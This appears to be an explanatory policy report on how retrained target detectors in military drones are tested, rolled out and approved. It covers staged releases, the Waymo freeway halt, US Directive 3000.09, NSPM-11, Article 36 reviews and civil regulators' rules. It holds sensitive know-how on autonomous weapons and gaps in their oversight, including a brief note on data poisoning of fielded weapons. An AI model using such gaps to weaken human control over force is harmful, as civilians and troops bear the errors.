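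Recognition is harder to guard this way. The monitor can measure distance and speed, but no simple, verified rule can determine whether the truck in the image is civilian. Engineers can instead verify limits on what the drone does, for example that it never marks a target outside a certain area or without an operator's confirmation. The safe response also depends on the situation. A robotaxi can usually pull over, but a drone that stops and hovers above enemy soldiers may be shot down.

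### Releasing an update in stages

Even after all these tests, an update may fail in ways nobody thought to test. Releasing it in stages limits how many vehicles are running it when that happens.

The team first saves an exact copy of the old version and writes down what would count as failure. Zhang and colleagues recommend setting the conditions to test, the permitted losses and the amount of data before anyone sees a result. Developers then choose one new version and stop changing it.

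Next, the new version runs alongside the old one. Both process the same video, but only the old one's reports reach the operators. If a small drone can't run two models at once, the team can replay its recordings through both on the ground. When the two models give the same answer for a vehicle, they are either both right or both wrong, so the update has made no difference. This lets the team limit the risk without labeling any video. If the models disagree on 3% of vehicles, the new version's error rate can be at most 3 percentage points higher than the old one's.

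Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, uses this fact to save labels. The method approves an update without labels if disagreements are rare enough. Otherwise, people label only a sample of the disagreements. In tests on recorded data, 56% of the harmless updates needed no labels. The audits that did need them used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled images at random. The savings shrink as disagreements become more common, and an update for snow is supposed to disagree with the old model often. The comparison also doesn't detect mistakes the two versions share, such as a camouflaged tank that both miss. If the old detector found only half the vehicles in snow, showing that the new one is no worse is weak evidence that it is safe enough to use.

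After the silent run, the new version is therefore tested on independently labelled images from the new front to measure its own error rate. If it fails, the old version stays in service. Zhang and colleagues warn against adjusting the new version and repeating the same test, since an adjusted model usually needs new test data.

If the update passes, the team first installs it on a few vehicles. Suppose three drones fly ten missions each. If the update causes a failure on 5% of flights, there is a 79% chance of at least one failure in those 30 flights. If it causes a failure on 1%, the chance is only 26%. A small release will usually reveal common faults but miss most rare ones, so the team should expand it gradually. Thirty flights without a failure suggest a failure rate below about 10%, and 300 suggest a rate below about 1%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical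 Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a more formal version of this approach called confidence bootstrapping, in which each period of safe operation justifies a somewhat longer or wider one.

During the release, people label a random sample of images because they can't measure accuracy from unlabelled video. They also have to account for the drones that don't return. If a faulty update makes drones crash, the recordings that come back are mostly from the flights where it worked. Strike drones that fly only once are harder to assess, because the evidence must come from video they sent before impact.

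Rolling back an update is quick if the old version is still on board and the team agreed in advance on what would trigger a rollback. But a rollback can't undo a strike on the wrong vehicle, and at a snowy front the old version may be more dangerous than the new one. In that case, it is better to restrict where either version may be used.

### Waymo leaves the freeways

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit to stop its driverless robotaxis from using freeways, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of the cars had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and a separate incident had involved Highway Patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries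 into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety.

The order applied only to California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets. It had offered them in five areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company narrowed its operational design domain to ordinary streets, where rides continued. This took effect far sooner than new software could have, and the existing evidence about street driving still applied.

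The case also illustrates how hard it is to show that a fix works. Waymo had already taken corrective steps after similar incidents on 18 May, and Potter notes that this was its second halt to freeway rides in California that year. Technopolis News reports that the new restriction will remain until Waymo shows that its corrections work. If a car wrongly enters one construction zone in every 1,000 it meets, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen. Simulation could supply some of these encounters. Waymo can also collect real ones, since EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that the company said it would continue freeway testing with trained specialists.

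An army could restrict an updated detector in the same way, for example by letting it report vehicles in open country but not on snowy roads with civilian traffic. But an enemy, unlike the construction crews that Waymo's cars encounter, may adapt to the restriction. If enemy drivers notice that the drones report nothing from those roads, they have a good reason to use them.

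## What do the rules require when a weapon's software changes?

Armed forces approve their own weapons, and later changes to them, under internal rules and the laws of war. Weapons have no outside regulator like the one in California that took Waymo's cars off the state's freeways by changing a permit. The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a directive from 2012.

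On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered another update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one. In October, NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) described the push for faster adoption of military AI. In December, Vincent (2026) described plans for a new drone command in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Neither article mentions a revised directive, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because neither is mainly about the directive. The 2023 text is still the best public guide to how the Pentagon handles software updates.

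### Which updates need whose approval

The directive covers weapons and excludes unarmed vehicles. It therefore does not apply to the reconnaissance drone with 20 snow images, even if an artillery crew fires at whatever the drone reports. It also does not apply to the Navy's mine-hunting vehicles, whose models the Navy can now update in days, as long as the vehicles only search.

The requirements for a weapon depend on whether an operator selects its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, an autonomous weapon needs a senior review, in which three top Pentagon officials must approve it before formal development and three must approve it again before it enters service. Systems that defend a base, ship or vehicle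 against incoming attacks are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment, such as missiles.

| System with a retrained detector | Tests of the change | Legal review of the change | New senior review if the change is substantial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unarmed reconnaissance drone | Not under the directive | Not under the directive | No |
| Strike drone that attacks only vehicles an operator has selected | Yes | Yes | No |
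| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Yes | Yes | No |
| Strike drone that selects its own targets | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A software update can move a weapon from one row to another. Under the directive's definitions, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target, but not a model of tank in general. If an update lets a strike drone attack any tank of a given model that it finds in an area, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon and needs a senior review, even if its detector is the same as before. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that there is no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the definitions.

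### Fast retraining as a safety requirement

Under the directive, a weapon's safety depends partly on how quickly its software can be changed. Testers must confirm that the algorithms in any weapon that uses AI can be "rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". Before an autonomous weapon enters service, the senior officials must also verify that tests have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

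The directive doesn't define "rapidly", so a manufacturer might claim to meet the requirement by loading new parameters within an hour, without counting the time needed to collect and label new images.

Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, later changes must go through regression testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive calls for automated tools wherever feasible. Testers must also identify any new operating states. In a conventional program, the states might be searching, tracking and attacking, and engineers can list the permitted transitions between them. If an update adds a state or a transition, the Pentagon's director of operational testing can order more tests, up to a test of the whole system.

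Retraining a detector usually adds no such state. The drone still searches, tracks and attacks in the same order, but it may now track ambulances. The general duty to test changes still applies, but the directive doesn't specify whether telling an ambulance from a troop carrier counts as a critical safety feature. A test could therefore cover only the abort command and the boundary of the permitted area, and miss the new mistake.

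The armed services must also watch for changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. A strike drone sent from summer farmland to a snowy front may need retesting even if its software hasn't changed.

### The gap that CSIS identified

Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the rules did not explain how senior review should handle retraining. CSIS described the review as "incredibly rigorous", which suits a weapon that changes every few years, but a machine-learning weapon might get new parameters every week. Treating each version as a new weapon would make frequent retraining impossible, while treating none as new would extend the officials' approval to models they had never examined.

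The 2023 text requires a new review when a modified weapon differs substantially from the approved version in its "system algorithms", missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, so that it falls outside the earlier approval. The rule doesn't mention retraining or define "substantially".

The need for a new review is easiest to judge when an update changes what a weapon may attack. If an army retrains a strike drone to attack covered cargo trucks because some now hide rocket launchers, the set of targets has changed, and a new review seems necessary. Retraining the detector to recognise the same trucks painted with zebra stripes probably doesn't need one, unless the original approval assumed that the enemy would not use paint. For a move from farmland to snow, the answer depends on the approval's wording. An approval for "armoured vehicles in eastern Europe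 in all seasons" would cover the move, but one for summer operations would not.

It is also unclear whether new parameters count as a new algorithm. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to test AI-enabled systems, defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model from the same algorithm. But that is the manual's definition, and an official could reasonably read "system algorithms" in the directive to include the trained model, because the model determines which vehicles the weapon attacks.

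The rule's baseline for a modified weapon is the version the officials approved, which is useful because small changes can add up. If ten updates each raise the share of civilian vehicles that a detector marks as military by half a percentage point, the tenth version is five points worse than the approved one. Someone still has to make that comparison, and the armed service that wants the update is responsible for submitting it. The service can ask a Pentagon working group whether a review is necessary, but doesn't have to.

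Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) reports that the 2023 revision created that group, added a flowchart, and lengthened the document from 15 pages to 24. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the directive inadequate, judged that the revision did not radically change the policy. The revision narrowed the gap on retraining by naming the kinds of change that matter, but it left officials to decide how much change is too much. Outsiders can't check how officials decide, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes.

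The directive has no separate rule for on-board learning. A strict reading would require testing every adjustment a weapon makes to its own detector in flight, which would rule out the practice. The directive could also be read loosely, so that testers approve the learning process once and whatever the weapon then learns counts as normal operation. The loose reading is reasonable for a flight controller that adjusts 12 numbers to cancel the wind, because engineers can test it across the whole range of winds it should handle, but it is much less convincing for a detector that trains on its own predictions.

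The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's separate section on testing, so an urgent update would still need tests. Congress included a provision on autonomous-weapon waivers in the fiscal 2026 defence act, and the Institute for Law & AI lists it among the act's notable measures.

### The order to rewrite the directive

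The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires a new text of the directive, then annual reviews because AI capabilities are changing quickly. The new text must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command and must follow the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum gives few other instructions about content.

That policy directs national security agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems rigorously and make sure they are reliable and controllable. Agencies must ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A drone maker therefore could not freely send a new detector to drones in service.

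Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that the new directive might relax its requirements for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping stricter ones for lethal weapons. This was a guess, published three days after the order. The 2023 text already exempts some non-lethal systems from senior review, so there is limited room to relax the requirements for non-lethal systems further.

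Competition is part of the case for speed. According to the memorandum, earlier administrations slowed AI adoption with undue bureaucracy while competitors developed autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. In a January speech quoted by NPR, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that moving too slowly endangers national security more than imperfectly aligned AI does. Vincent reported that adaptation is part of the official mission of the new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is meant to be ready for initial operations by 1 October 2027.

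Slow approval can also make updates arrive too late to be useful. If an enemy repaints its trucks every 14 days, six days of retraining and eight days of approval would deliver each update just as the paint changes. Troops would use the old detector in the meantime, so a late review could do as much harm as a missed test. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, said in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that policy on this technology can be outdated within six months.

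In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned that a hurried revision could compress testing and weaken human judgement over the use of force, which could lead to strikes on American troops, allies or civilians (Gallego, 2026). After such an incident, a host country might restrict American bases or flights. That would give adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating weapons that the United States had fielded in haste.

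Research on data poisoning makes this last concern plausible, although no enemy is publicly known to have done it to a weapon. How much danger a faster process adds depends on which steps the Pentagon removes. Separating software updates from hardware maintenance, as the Navy did, does not reduce safety, but cutting a test from 300 vehicles to 30 leaves far more errors undiscovered.

Gallego asked for answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That may describe current practice, but the directive doesn't require it. CSIS pointed out that "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text calls instead for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who was tasked with updating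 the directive in 2022, was less worried than Gallego. He said the current version was meant to adapt to new technologies and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

Congress could make some requirements harder to change by writing them into law. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would do this for parts of the directive's testing rules and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

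Rules on updates need people to carry them out, and a service that doesn't monitor a weapon can't tell when changed conditions call for new tests. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, NPR reported. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors compared the projects with a non-binding 2021 memo, not with the directive.

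### What testers must ask about training

The December 2024 manual covers learning systems in more detail than the directive does. It applies to AI-enabled military systems in general, so unlike the directive it can cover an unarmed reconnaissance drone. It requires test plans to explain when, how and how often developers train each model, and whether they do so during the tests. If developers retrain a detector halfway through a test on 300 vehicles, testers have examined two models on 150 vehicles each, and neither result provides as much evidence as 300 trials of one model would. The plans must also track versions of the data and the model, specify the regression tests, and relate changes in performance to earlier results.

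Several other provisions address problems that appear when teams update models often:

- Testers keep an independent set of test data that developers never see. It must include unfamiliar examples as well as familiar ones, and should become more comprehensive over time.
- Evaluators consider the effects of compressing a model to fit the computer on board.
- Programme managers decide in advance which events after deployment will trigger new tests, and plan how fresh data could reach the people who update the model.

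Tests of how well a system survives attack must include data poisoning. For example, testers could add mislabelled examples of tanks to a copy of the training data and see whether the developers' checks catch them before the next version is ready. The manual itself sets no pass mark, such as the amount of poisoned data a system must withstand.

Test organisations must also support monitoring of systems in service and allow "timely detection of data drift", a gradual change in the incoming data. The manual's examples of suitable safeguards include automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. It encourages rollback but does not require it for every system.

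The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types of AI", which include some of the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict. The Department of Defense intends to extend the manual to these types when test procedures for them mature. The exclusion does not ban them, and a strike drone that learned to fly by trial and error would still have to meet the directive's general testing requirements, but its testers would have no detailed procedure to follow.

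The rules do not prohibit on-board learning as such, but testers must describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges as a system "learns and changes its behavior" in response to the data it receives. For a detector that adapts during flight, they could replay several long missions, let the model adapt to each, and then test all the resulting versions on the same independent images. This would show how far the model drifts in those missions, but not how far it might drift in others.

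The manual may have changed since 2024. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon to bring all relevant guidance into line with the new policy, though it doesn't cancel the manual by name. It also sets a 120-day deadline, 3 October 2026, for standard methods of testing national security AI. These methods could replace or supplement parts of the manual.

### When learning calls for a new legal review

Most countries have no public equivalent of these American documents, but many have a duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and of modifications to them.

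Article 36 doesn't define when a changed weapon counts as a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, advised in its 2006 guide to these reviews that states should also review weapons they modify after approval. Taken literally, this would include every weapon whose detector is retrained.

A more workable standard is whether the update changes a fact the lawyers relied on. Suppose they approved a strike drone for roads with little civilian traffic because its detector marked no more than 1% of civilian vehicles as military. If a retrained version mismarks 4%, the old approval no longer has a sound basis. If the new version runs faster but gives the same answers, the lawyers have little to reconsider. They need test results for each version to tell which case applies, so a legal review can't be much faster than the tests.

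After field retraining, lawyers can do this check just before the new version goes out. On-board learning has no such point, and no legal office could review every version that a fleet of learning drones produces. Lawyers could instead review the learning process and its limits, but they would need to know how bad the detector could become within those limits. Without a reliable answer, the army would have to freeze the parts of the software that select targets and allow learning only elsewhere, such as in flight control.

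In 2021 the Red Cross went further than asking for reviews and recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for limits on where, for how long and against what states may use the rest. A weapon that retrains its own target detector during an attack would be hard to reconcile with the first recommendation, because the commander who launches it can't know which version will choose the target. Freezing the software doesn't automatically satisfy that recommendation either, because a fixed detector can be just as unpredictable in conditions where nobody has tested it.

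Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty on conventional weapons. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles that include assessing risks during design, testing and deployment. Their expert group was most recently asked to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus, in time for the treaty's conference in November 2026. Under the consensus rule, any government can block a text, and both Russia and the United States have long resisted a binding treaty. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it and would probably take years to come into force. Until then, each country decides for itself whether a software update needs a new review.

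### How civil regulators treat learning systems

Civil regulators have faced the same choice between approving every version and approving none. Since 2022, American law has let makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will retrain and test the software, and what risks the changes could bring. If the Food and Drug Administration approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Other changes may need one.

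The European Union's AI Act excludes AI that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, but it takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs become its future training data, the same loop that can trap a drone on one road.

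The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning is stricter. It covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval, and it excludes online learning, in which a model keeps changing in operation. An airline could still use an improved model, but the developers would have to train it on the ground and obtain approval for the new version.

| Rules | Planned retraining by the developer | Learning in use |
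|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | No new senior review if the change stays within the earlier approval | No separate rule |
| US medical devices | No new application if the change follows an approved plan | Possible within an approved plan |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No new assessment if the provider documented the change in advance | Allowed, with safeguards against feedback loops |
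| European aviation guidance | New version needs approval | Outside the guidance |

An army could adopt the medical approach without changing the directive's wording. The original request for approval might state that the manufacturer will retrain a strike drone's detector each month on labelled local images, keep the same list of targets, and test each version on several hundred vehicles that were not in its training data. The request would set the highest acceptable error rate for civilian vehicles and require the old version to stay in service if the new one failed the test. Senior officials would then approve the first model and the method for updating it.

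Such a plan works best for changes that developers can foresee, such as a hospital buying another scanner or a weapon having to work in snow, in fog or with a new camera. An enemy, however, will look for a disguise that the plan doesn't cover. When such a disguise appears, the army has to seek a new review, get an urgent waiver or stop using the weapon against targets it can no longer identify reliably.
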